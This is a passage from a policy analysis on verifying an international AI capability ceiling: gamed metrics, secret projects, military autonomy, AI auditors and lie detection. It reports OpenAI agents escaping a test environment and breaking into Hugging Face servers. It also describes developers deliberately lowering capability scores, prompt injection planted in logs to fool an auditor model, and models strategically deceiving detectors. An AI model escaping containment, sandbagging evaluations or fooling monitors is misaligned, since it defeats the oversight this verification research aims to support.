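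Three successive versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, for a time, this kind of further training improved models about as much as making them larger did, at a tiny fraction of the cost. A violator could therefore start from a lawful model and use far fewer chips than a full training run requires.

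This affects what a treaty should measure. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the stronger model. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, whereas to lower a broad capability score it would have to weaken its product or lie. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think developers could game the measure, though they think a limit on it would be better than nothing.

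Kaplan's point about capability scores applies to a company that is selling its best model. A company with a model above the ceiling would not be selling it and would want a low score, so inspectors could not rely on commercial incentives to keep the results honest.

If further training can add 22 points, a model that scores 5 points below the ceiling is not safely under it. Inspectors could demand a wide margin, which would forbid many useful models, or control what happens after the test. A permit might cover one version of a model, with a stated set of tools and a maximum running time per task, and expire after a few months. The auditors at the data center could check that the company ran only that version. But as outsiders discovered better ways to use old models, permits would need to expire sooner or require wider margins. Nobody could recall a copy that had left the data center.

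### Whether a company could keep a leap secret

Inspectors can test an AI system only if they know it exists. A company might make a sudden advance, perhaps by using AI to automate its research, and try to keep it secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as somewhat unlikely but plausible.

The company might hide the model because it fears that a foreign state would steal it, that rivals would race harder, or that its own government would shut the project down or take it over. It would also have less reason to please customers if the best use of the model was further research.

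The main reason to think a developer could secretly exceed the ceiling is that fewer people would know. Past engineering projects of this size needed thousands of staff, any of whom could talk. A small group of researchers directing AI systems would be easier to keep quiet, and the systems cannot quit and disclose the work. The company would not need new buildings either, since a data center running research looks much like one serving customers. It could keep selling weaker models for income.

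The essay also sets out the case against. Training might depend on contact with large numbers of customers. Secrecy might also make it harder to attract investors and job applicants, who respond to public success, and the essay roughly guesses that such a project would cost $10–100 billion. Foreign intelligence services might find out anyway. AI Futures Project notes that Stalin was well informed about the Manhattan Project even though it was hidden from the US Congress. Such spying would only partly help a treaty, because a government that discovered a leap in capability might prefer to copy it rather than report it.

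The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 1% chance a year of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so within three months is then 92% if 1,000 people know and 12% if 50 do. Defectors from weapons programs had years to come forward, but an employee of an AI developer might have only weeks before the advance became irreversible.

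A whistleblower would also have to be believed. The essay points out that the public hears exaggerated claims about AI all the time and might dismiss a real warning as hype. A participant in the discussion thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's output, research logs or a large volume of internal correspondence. Treaty inspectors could accept much less evidence because they would already have access to the company's data centers. An employee might only need to tell them which job to examine.

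To avoid depending on individual courage, AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal models once they pass set levels, let at least ten thousand outside researchers test the models under supervision, and allow employees to criticize the company's safety arguments in public without prior approval. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun some of this. Both have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and both published data in late 2026 that they had long kept from competitors. These steps are voluntary, so a company with something to hide could stop.

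### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how unclear the line between a leak and a safety report can be. It followed a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

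OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI's first statement accused the researchers of mishandling information outside established procedures but did not identify the information.

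The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Their joint letter said that Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

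Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence and the researchers dispute its conclusion. The two sides may agree that information went to METR and differ only over whether the researchers were allowed to send it that way. Companies need to protect some information, because a leaked training method could help a covert project elsewhere. But if a company alone decides what its staff may tell an evaluator, it can limit what the evaluator learns.

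A treaty could settle part of this in advance. It could list what any employee may give inspectors without asking the company, require inspectors to keep it confidential, and have someone other than the employer judge alleged abuses. Employees at a company suspected of exceeding the ceiling would then know before speaking whether they would be breaking a rule.

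## Concealed military automation

Armed forces keep secrets lawfully and with their government's help, so they would be harder to inspect than any company. They also own machines that look the same whether a person or a computer controls them.

Suppose a state declares 1,000 armed drones as remotely piloted. Each drone sends video to a console, where an operator chooses a target and gives the order to fire. But the drones have a hidden mode in which onboard software chooses the target and fires, which would make them autonomous weapons. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that the difference may be a single software setting. Hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets, so a violator would not need the rare materials or skills that reveal a nuclear program. A state could automate a warship or a command system in the same way.

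Software that recognizes a tank and steers a drone toward it can be small, and would probably fall far below a ceiling on general capability. A drone with a hidden mode for doing this would violate the treaty only if the treaty also limited what AI may control, or if the drone took orders from a forbidden model at headquarters. The forbidden model would be the more serious violation, because it could plan a whole campaign while the operators merely passed on its decisions.

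### What an inspection would give away

In a July 2025 study, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a "very limited" extent today, and to a "limited" extent after five years of serious effort. They expect political barriers to remain severe even if the technology improves, mainly because an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to defeat it. An inspector who opened a drone to check who controls the trigger might also learn the range of its cameras and how it handles jamming.

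Software updates are another obstacle. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that armed forces would refuse to let anyone read their control programs, and that a state could upload a different version soon after an inspection anyway. An army that updated its drones every month would change their software twelve times between yearly inspections.

Harack and colleagues describe a possible remedy in which both sides would watch technicians load an approved model onto a drone. The drone would then encrypt the model with a key that never leaves the device. Inspectors would record a fingerprint of the encrypted model and could later check it against the drone, or perhaps even its wreckage. They would never see the model, so they could not steal it. As far as the researchers know, nobody has built the necessary hardware, and developing it might take several years. Each update would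 need a new approval.

Another option is to design the drone so that its onboard AI cannot reach the firing circuit. Inspectors would have to examine the wiring, and the inspection could reveal secrets. A computer at headquarters could still send the firing signal in place of a person, although the drones would then depend on a link that an enemy might jam.

### Records of human orders

Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 that inspectors should check attacks afterward instead of trying to prove what a weapon is able to do. If one of the 1,000 drones fired a missile, the check would work like this:

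1. The console records the video and data shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander.
2. The drone separately records the launch and its time.
3. Equipment at the console computes a hash of its record, adds the time, and sends both to the drone, which stores them. This is evidence that the two were in contact.
4. Equipment on the drone computes a hash of the drone's own record.
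5. Inspectors collect the hashes during visits or over a secure connection. The army keeps the original recordings.
6. Months later, inspectors choose an attack at random or because it looks suspicious. The army hands over the recordings, and inspectors recompute the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed them.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks. A drone that destroys itself on impact would have to send its data to the console first. The delay protects secrets that matter during the fighting, but human inspectors who viewed the recordings would still learn about the army's equipment and methods. Harack and colleagues would prefer a program that checks the recordings without showing them to anyone, but they expect it to be extremely difficult to write, partly because legal rules are hard to express in code.

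The recordings also can't show whether the operator made a real decision. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic's model was proposing targets in the US campaign against Iran. An operator who approved such a proposal every ten seconds would leave a complete set of recordings. Inspectors could see how quickly the operator approved proposals, but the treaty would have to define how much human thought was enough.

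A bigger weakness for a permanent ceiling is that the method checks how states use weapons, not what they possess. A state at peace carries out no attacks, so it could keep the hidden mode ready for twenty years without being detected by this method, then switch it on when a war began. It might also stop recording its attacks, and inspectors would then have to learn of them from witnesses or wreckage. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

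No treaty requires such records. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and the members settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The consensus requirement gives every member a veto.

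### Exercises, radio links and wreckage

Altmann would also let inspectors visit bases and observe exercises, as European states have done under agreements on conventional forces. Observers could look for drones that react faster than a person could, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control. Kallenborn cautions that drones following programmed routes can resemble an autonomous swarm, so observers should watch how they respond to unexpected events.

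Observers could also compare the number of drones with the number of trained operators. If the army wanted to keep 200 of its 1,000 drones in the air around the clock, with one operator each, it would need about 1,000 operators working in shifts. If it had trained only 100, it would have to explain how it meant to fly the drones. But a large army could easily afford 900 extra operators to support a false declaration.

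Communication links offer a similar check. If each drone sent back video at 5 megabits a second, 200 drones would produce a gigabit a second, and foreign intelligence services could look for the signals. Drones that kept choosing new targets while jamming blocked their links would clearly not be under remote control. However, a state could send dummy video, leave the hidden mode off in every exercise, or program the software to wait a few seconds before firing. Some drones also trail a fiber-optic cable, which gives off no radio signal.

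War would produce better evidence, because the other side would recover crashed drones. Kallenborn considers a drone's inability to receive commands strong evidence that it is autonomous. But the drones in this example can receive commands, so investigators would have to recover the software or the flight logs. Military drones may encrypt both or self-destruct.

### Counting drones and onboard chips

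Traditional arms control has mostly limited the number of clearly identifiable weapons, as JAPCC's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* explains. Inspectors could count 1,000 drones in a day without learning whether any had a hidden mode. Even counting would be difficult in a major war, since Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones.

The chips inside a weapon are more informative. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes checking whether a weapon contains AI chips and which of its systems they control. Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone cannot operate autonomously. Finding one proves little, because a drone may use the same chip to guide its last seconds of flight toward a target a person has chosen.

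States could agree to keep drones' onboard computing power or memory too low for full autonomy. Over decades, they would have to lower the limit as software became more efficient, and replace the chips in existing drones. They would also need to prevent quick swaps to more powerful circuit boards when war broke out.

Onboard chips could also serve as a reserve of computing power for exceeding a capability ceiling. A million drones, each carrying a chip with a hundredth of an H100's computing power, would together match 10,000 H100s, but their small memories and slow links would make them nearly useless for training a large model. A warship would be a better place to hide a cluster. If it could spare one megawatt, it could run about 770 H100s, cooled by seawater, which is enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in five or six weeks. A chip register would have to include chips on ships and in military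 stores of spare parts.

### What Washington and Beijing publish

The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued a six-page AI strategy for the armed forces on 9 January. Its seven leading projects include Swarm Forge, to test new ways of fighting with AI; Agent Network, to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution"; and GenAI.mil, to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. The department wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and says it will invest in computing power from datacenters to devices in the field.

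The public text does not give the number or location of the chips, the capability of the military versions of the models, or which weapons may fire without a human order. At least one classified annex covers further special initiatives. The department has its officials report progress on the projects every month, so much of what inspectors would want to know is probably written down where only people with security clearances can read it. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Outsiders can therefore know which companies supply the models without knowing how the armed forces have modified them.

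China's closest public counterpart is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office. In a short section on military AI, the office promises that China will keep weapons under human control and says it will not join an AI arms race. The section includes no project names or figures for computing power. In the section on nuclear weapons, the office writes that openness about intentions and policies has the most practical value at present. If China took the same approach to AI, inspectors would have promises but no figures to check.

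Other Chinese announcements are similarly vague. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping's call in July for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies". New regulations on military theory, which shapes how the Chinese armed forces plan to fight, took effect in March. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* notes that the military has not released the full text.

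*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the documents describe drone swarms that would identify, track and attack targets independently. Such requests show what an army wants, but not whether it has received those systems or switched them on. CSET's summary of *China's Military AI Wish List* still recommends watching procurement records for early signs of deployment. A state that expected inspectors to read its requests could stop publishing them.

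### How large an exemption could be

Inspectors can learn little from the weapons themselves, so the best place to enforce a capability ceiling is the data center where a military trains its models. Training a forbidden model takes far more computing power than a drone carries. But data center inspections could miss minor changes to a permitted model, as well as small targeting models, which an army might train on a few unregistered chips.

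Armed forces would probably ask to exempt their data centers from the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues count as one goal of verification, and a large enough exemption would make the ceiling ineffective.

The table shows how many H100e could reach each proposed training limit in one year, at 40% of peak speed. Each state's total exemption would have to stay below that number, however many sites it covered. The last two columns show how far the number would fall in five years if better methods kept reducing the computation needed for the same capability by a factor of 3 a year, or by a factor of 1.2 a year if research were tightly restricted.

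| Training limit (operations) | H100e needed today | After 5 years, threefold progress | After 5 years, 1.2-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 79 | Less than 1 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | 3 | 320 |
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 33 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 330 | 32,000 |

Even under the loosest limit, an exemption for 0.4% of a world stock of 20 million H100e would let one state train a forbidden model within a year. A safe exemption would have to be smaller, because the army could train for longer or strengthen a permitted model.

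Ordinary military work could easily need more chips than the number that could break a limit of 10²⁶ operations. If one H100e could serve a hundred of the three million people who are to use GenAI.mil, which is a guess, the service would need 30,000, almost four times that number. A treaty could exempt the small chips inside weapons with much less risk, provided that inspectors could check that nobody was collecting them for a data center.

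In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centers off sensitive military sites and separating AI chips from other computers, whose power use could hide what the AI chips were doing. Harack and colleagues think an army could eventually show that it was following rules on running models without revealing anything else, including where its chips are. That would make it harder to justify exempting armies entirely.

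### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how states can open military sites without giving up all their secrets. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, the council would have to vote for an inspection before it could go ahead.

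The host must admit the inspectors but may limit what they see, an arrangement called managed access. It can remove documents, cover equipment, log off computers, and ask inspectors to choose only some of the buildings to inspect. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for banned or controlled chemicals. As under the Additional Protocol, a host that withholds access has to try to prove its compliance in another way.

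These rules would suit a search for undeclared AI chips at a military base, where inspectors could accept a yes-or-no answer on whether the number of chips matched the register. They would work less well for finding out what the chips or drones had been doing. The convention lets the host cover computers because inspectors are looking for chemicals, but in an AI inspection the computers are the evidence. The host can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country before letting them into the site. Chemicals can leave traces for much longer, whereas a technician could restore a drone's declared software in minutes. Military data centers would therefore need recording devices installed long before anyone became suspicious.

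A right to inspect also helps only if governments use it. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, even though members sometimes accused one another of violations. Governments may be just as reluctant to demand entry to a rival's military data center, so an AI treaty should schedule routine visits that no government has to request.

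## Whether superhuman AI helps the violator or the inspector

An inspectorate has limited staff, and governments will restrict what inspectors can see. AI could ease both limits, but it could also help hide a covert project. Plan A relies on two AI tools in particular: an auditor that reads everything at a site and reports only whether the owner kept the rules, and reliable lie detection for officials and scientists. Larsen calls these "AI Silver Bullet" technologies and lists them among those researchers have yet to develop.

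### An auditor that forgets what it read

A human inspector who searches a company's files for a violation will remember its trade secrets. Lawfare points out that code need not store or transmit anything beyond its result, and that all sides can read the code beforehand to confirm this. Ordinary code cannot judge whether a messy set of job records hides a forbidden training run, but a language model might be able to.

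*Auditor in a box*, a post on LessWrong, describes a prototype. It runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inside a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner and issues an attestation of exactly which code it is running. Suppose inspectors want to know whether a company trained an undeclared model last week. The audit would go like this:

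1. The two sides agree on a plan that lists the records the model will read, the questions it will answer and the permitted output. Both sign it.
2. The box loads the plan, and each side checks the attestation to confirm that nobody has changed the code.
3. The company encrypts its job logs and training code so that only the box can read them.
4. The model reads everything and reaches a verdict. A simple filter lets out a single bit, for "violation" or "no violation".
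5. If the verdict is "violation", the company has a fixed time to appeal by giving the box more evidence or proposing a better question. The box judges the appeal in secret too.
6. The box publishes a short note on every appeal, so a company that keeps trying small changes until one works leaves a visible trail.

The filter protects the company even if the auditor is dishonest. At one audit a week, the box would release 52 bits a year, so leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 150 billion years. The notes on appeals would release a little more, since each contains a few words. Appeals also make false alarms easy to correct, so inspectors can set the auditor to raise an alarm on weak evidence.

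Either side could still tamper with the audit. The company could leave a job out of the records, and the box could not detect the omission. A reader of the post suggested letting the box query the data center's own systems instead of accepting files. *If you can't trust, then verify* combines a similar auditor with hashes recorded at the time of the work, so that altered records would not match them. But neither remedy covers chips hidden from the box. *Auditor in a box* therefore has human auditors return periodically to confirm that the box is still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions.

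The company could also plant an instruction in its logs telling the model to report no violation. Because the company can download an identical copy of the model, it could test different wordings until one worked. A secret model would be harder to fool, but the company would then have to trust it. The same reader described how a hostile model could spy with a single bit, by raising a false alarm if it finds a particular training technique. The inspectors would then know that the company uses the technique, even if the company wins its appeal.

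One remedy is to use five models from developers in five countries and release only the majority's verdict. If each model had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more were corrupt would be about 0.9%. Real models are less independent because they learn from much of the same text, so one planted instruction might fool several of them.

Lawfare's argument for code also applies to only part of the box. Both sides can read the filter line by line, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters and prove how it will behave on every input. The processor is another weak point, because attackers can sometimes extract data from trusted execution environments. So far the prototype has run only example plans, which shows that the procedure works but not that it would survive an attack by a state.

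### Lie detection: the hope and the evidence

With a reliable lie detector, inspectors could ask a head of government whether a covert project existed. In *AI 2040*, international agreements become much more stable once such devices work, because anyone who plans to cheat needs an excuse for refusing the test. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic review, puts the chance that reliable lie detection arrives in time at about 70%, but this is one reviewer's guess and is not based on any experiment.

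Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* that the Pentagon agency in charge of US security clearances has asked for $30.3 million over five years, from 2027 to 2031, to modernize the polygraph. The agency wants contactless sensors and AI that scores the results, which it would use to vet staff and look for insider threats. Congress had not approved the request by late September. Of two earlier prototypes, one uses ordinary cameras to measure heart and breathing rates, and the other tracks head movement, skin temperature and pore activity.

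Experts quoted in Stanciuc's article think AI would add uncertainty to a test that is already weak. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes slides showing that, as of July, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Critics told Sternstein that such methods lack scientific backing and would compound errors. The agency replied that its current research does not include language models, voice analysis or fleeting facial expressions. It did not address software in the slides that looks for deceptive patterns in speech and writing.

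JASON (2008), the advisory group that also studied underground sites, raised similar objections when it reviewed the detection of deception for the Pentagon. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2021) reports that JASON found none of the newer techniques mature, including thermal imaging, eye tracking and laser measurement of the heartbeat. The polygraph did much better than chance when examiners asked about a specific incident, but it was not useful for screening or at a distance, the two uses the Pentagon now has in mind. JASON called voice stress analysis useless and joked that a cardboard box covered in foil would be cheaper and might still frighten people into honesty, though this would be less likely to work on a state's weapons scientists.

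Screening fails mainly because liars are rare. Suppose inspectors question 2,000 officials and scientists, ten of whom know about a covert project and deny it, using a lie detector that is right 90% of the time. It would flag nine of the ten liars, along with 199 honest people. For even half of the flagged people to be liars, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 220 honest people.

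The same device would be much more useful once another method had produced a lead. If inspectors asked the 20 people who worked in a suspicious hall whether it had held AI chips, they would expect about 18 flags if everyone was lying and two if everyone was honest. This assumes that the errors are independent, and they would be less independent if a government trained all 20 people to beat the test.

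Even a perfect lie detector would reveal only what a person believes. The Soviet government kept Biopreparat's civilian staff away from high-level decisions, and a state could likewise have inspectors question officials who knew nothing. A ruler with the only working detector could also use it to find people who might report a covert project. Larsen still thinks faster development of the technology would be good on balance, provided it is open enough to keep any one government from capturing it.

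### Fewer people to talk, and better forgeries

AI could replace most of the staff who might reveal a covert project. If each person who knew about the project had a 0.1% chance a year of revealing it, a leak within ten years would be almost certain with a staff of 1,000 but only 26% likely with a staff of 30. A government that needs only 30 people can also choose the most loyal and watch them closely.

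*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but spread so much disinformation and noise that human spies become more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate. Inspectors could therefore depend more on human sources just as covert projects employ fewer people and states get better at catching spies.

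Inspectors could instead question the AI workers. If they obtained a copy of one, they could ask it the same question thousands of times, erasing its memory in between, which they cannot do with a person. But they would need to know when it was lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector*, Smith and Chughtai (2025) explain that testing a deception detector requires clear examples of both honesty and strategic deception by models, and that good examples of strategic deception are hard to produce. A detector might work well on simple lies that researchers had instructed a model to tell, but fail on a model with a reason to lie. *AI 2040* assumes that AI lie detectors become reliable only in 2037.

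A covert project could also use AI to invent years of consistent payrolls, delivery notes and maintenance logs for a factory that makes nothing. Human forgers tend to make mistakes when hundreds of documents have to agree, but a capable AI would make fewer. The best defense is to compare the documents with records the forger does not control, such as a foreign supplier's accounts, old satellite images, or hashes that inspectors collected years earlier. Inspectors can also check whether the goods listed on an invoice, such as aluminum ore, were actually delivered.

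The greatest benefit for the violator would probably be faster algorithmic progress, since a project with fewer chips leaves fewer physical signs.

### Cheap analysis and better sensors

Inspectors would gain most from AI where they already have more data than people can read. If a satellite search produced 1,000 false leads and a human analyst needed two weeks to check each one against permits, company filings and trade records, the work would take about 40 analyst-years. AI systems could do it in days and repeat it every month. For biological weapons, the Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends similar uses of AI, such as planning inspections from satellite images and tracing suspicious purchases.

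*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, estimates that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. The paper adds that this output has not yet fundamentally changed national power, either because AI is not capable enough or because nobody has found the right way to use it. Inspectors would face the same difficulty, since even a vast amount of analysis cannot reveal a building that no sensor recorded.

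AI could also improve the sensors. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have reached the level otherwise expected around 2130. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life.

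Such sensors might find a data center on the seabed, which today's listening devices could detect only from nearby. But governments would hesitate to let inspectors use them. Nuclear-armed states put missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find, and a network that could detect an undersea data center might also detect a submarine. Turning scientific progress into working equipment also takes shipyards, money and permission. And if the ceiling were low enough to rule out a tenfold acceleration, inspectors would not have these sensors, but a successful violator could still develop quieter pumps.

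### A model of hiding and finding

In Allison and Herzog's nuclear model, P is the score for tools that help a secret program, and D is the score for tools that help detect it. P starts at 20 and rises along a smooth curve toward a maximum of 120, which represents physical limits on handling nuclear material. D starts at 50 and rises in steps. With ordinary investment, it gains 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven. With a large early effort, it gains 12 points after one year, 10 more after three, and another 10 after six.

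The gap between the scores, G = P − D, determines the chance of detecting a program:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4G))

The 0.1 is a 10% chance of detection however good the concealment is. A large early effort raises the 0.4 to 0.6, which makes detection more sensitive to the gap. The model multiplies the chance of escaping detection by the rate of attempts, 5% a year, and adds up the results over ten years. The 5% is based on ten technically advanced states each having a 0.5% chance of making an attempt in a given year. Allison and Herzog compare it with a rate of about 6% a year based on programs discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found.

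With "opportunism", attempts become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected program within ten years.

| P doubles about every | Ordinary upgrades | Large early upgrades | Ordinary, with opportunism | Large early, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
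| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the fastest case, under the equations, P overtakes D after about 13 months with ordinary investment. The large upgrades fail because they postpone this by only four months, and the later ones never catch up. Without opportunism, 33% is close to the model's worst possible result. If concealment had been far ahead from the first day, the figure would be 36%, because states would still attempt only one program every twenty years on average.

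The most encouraging result depends on running the equations for only ten years. In the slow case with large early upgrades, P is only two points behind D then and overtakes it about four months later. If the same equations run for thirty years with no further upgrades, the chance of an undetected program rises from 0.3% to about 59%. A permanent ceiling would need repeated large upgrades.

All these percentages depend on scores that nobody has measured. The chance of detection falls from 89% when inspectors lead by five points to 21% when they trail by five, so a small error in the starting scores or growth rates could shift the dangerous period by years. Under Allison and Herzog's equations, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would lower the chance of escape only from 90% to 85%, although they write that it would halve the risk in the fast cases.

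Their broader conclusion is easier to defend. When concealment improves very quickly, governments gain more by slowing the spread of tools that help violators, or by reducing states' reasons to cheat, than by buying better detectors. For an AI ceiling, this would mean restricting chips and research as well as watching for violations.

### When quantity can make up for quality

Allison and Herzog let concealment and detection improve independently. A capability ceiling would link them. Until a covert project crosses the ceiling, its AI is no better than what inspectors may lawfully use. After that, the project can use AI that inspectors are still barred from using.

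Inspectors would have far more computing power than a violator. If treaty members gave them just 1% of a legal stock of 20 million H100e, they would have 200,000, twice as many as a large hidden data center. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo argues that a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with legal projects. But his argument depends on Plan A's growing stock of legal chips, which would let the number of AI copies double once or twice a year. A fixed ceiling might stop that growth much earlier.

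More computing power helps a weaker AI only when it has some chance of finding the answer and can recognize it. Even if each independent attempt had only a 0.01% chance of spotting an inconsistency in a factory's records, 30,000 attempts would probably find it, at an affordable cost. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so inspectors would want several different models.

Quantity is therefore most useful for searching images, matching records and following up leads. Pruet and colleagues note that models can do many otherwise impossible tasks given enough computing power to think them through, so quantity helps with other tasks too. Specialized tools might add still more. A ceiling on general capability could permit software that reads satellite images better than any person, although Pruet and colleagues think the boundary between specialized and general systems is blurring.

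Quantity helps much less when inspectors have to judge the work of a more capable AI. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports a warning that checking a model's outputs with another model requires a trusted monitor at least as capable as the model being checked. Inspectors could never lawfully have such a monitor for a forbidden model, because the monitor would also exceed the ceiling. The workshop also covered methods that examine a model's internal computations, which might reduce the inspectors' disadvantage, but only for models they can access.

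Treaty members could let a joint inspectorate keep one AI above the ceiling, but intelligence services would want to steal it. Raising the ceiling for everyone would also give inspectors better tools, but it would narrow the gap between permitted and dangerous AI. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that AI may become capable enough to enforce a tenfold slowdown in research only a modest time before it is too late to start one. It also predicts that AI will be of little use for enforcement when such a deal begins.

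### Before the ceiling is crossed

Inspectors have their best chance of finding a covert project while it is still collecting chips, preparing buildings and training its model. As an illustration, they might have a 20% chance a year of finding it during this period but only 2% a year afterward, because the forbidden AI then helps to hide it.

| Preparation before crossing | Found before crossing | Found in the next ten years | Still hidden |
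|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 1 year | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 6 months | 11% | 16% | 73% |

With three years of preparation, doubling the first rate to 40% would raise the total share found from 58% to 82%. Doubling the second rate to 4% would raise it only to 66%, and some of those discoveries would come too late to undo the project's advantage. Inspectors should therefore direct most of their effort at chips, construction and large experiments. Treaty members can also give inspectors more time through rules that lengthen preparation, such as limits on how many chips one owner may keep together.

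This strategy relies on the inspectors' advantage in sensors and imagery, which lasts only as long as a violation needs enough equipment to notice. Even a superhuman AI could not make the heat from 150 megawatts disappear or change the number of chips that a foreign inspector had already counted at the factory gate, but it could find a way to do the same work with fewer chips. Allison and Herzog could assume a lasting physical limit for nuclear programs, but nobody knows of a comparable one for AI.

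The case for AI auditors, and for lie detectors that work on AI, rests mainly on software, where the more capable side has the advantage and heat is no help. Those tools also have to reach the right machines, since even an incorruptible auditor would read only the records of the chips connected to it. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for monitoring data centers, objected that the scheme could fail if a government and its companies built data centers without inspectors' knowledge. The reply acknowledged this as an important problem that the design did not try to solve.

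Governments can start verifying before either tool is ready. Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. Their conclusion applies mostly to data centers that inspectors already know about.
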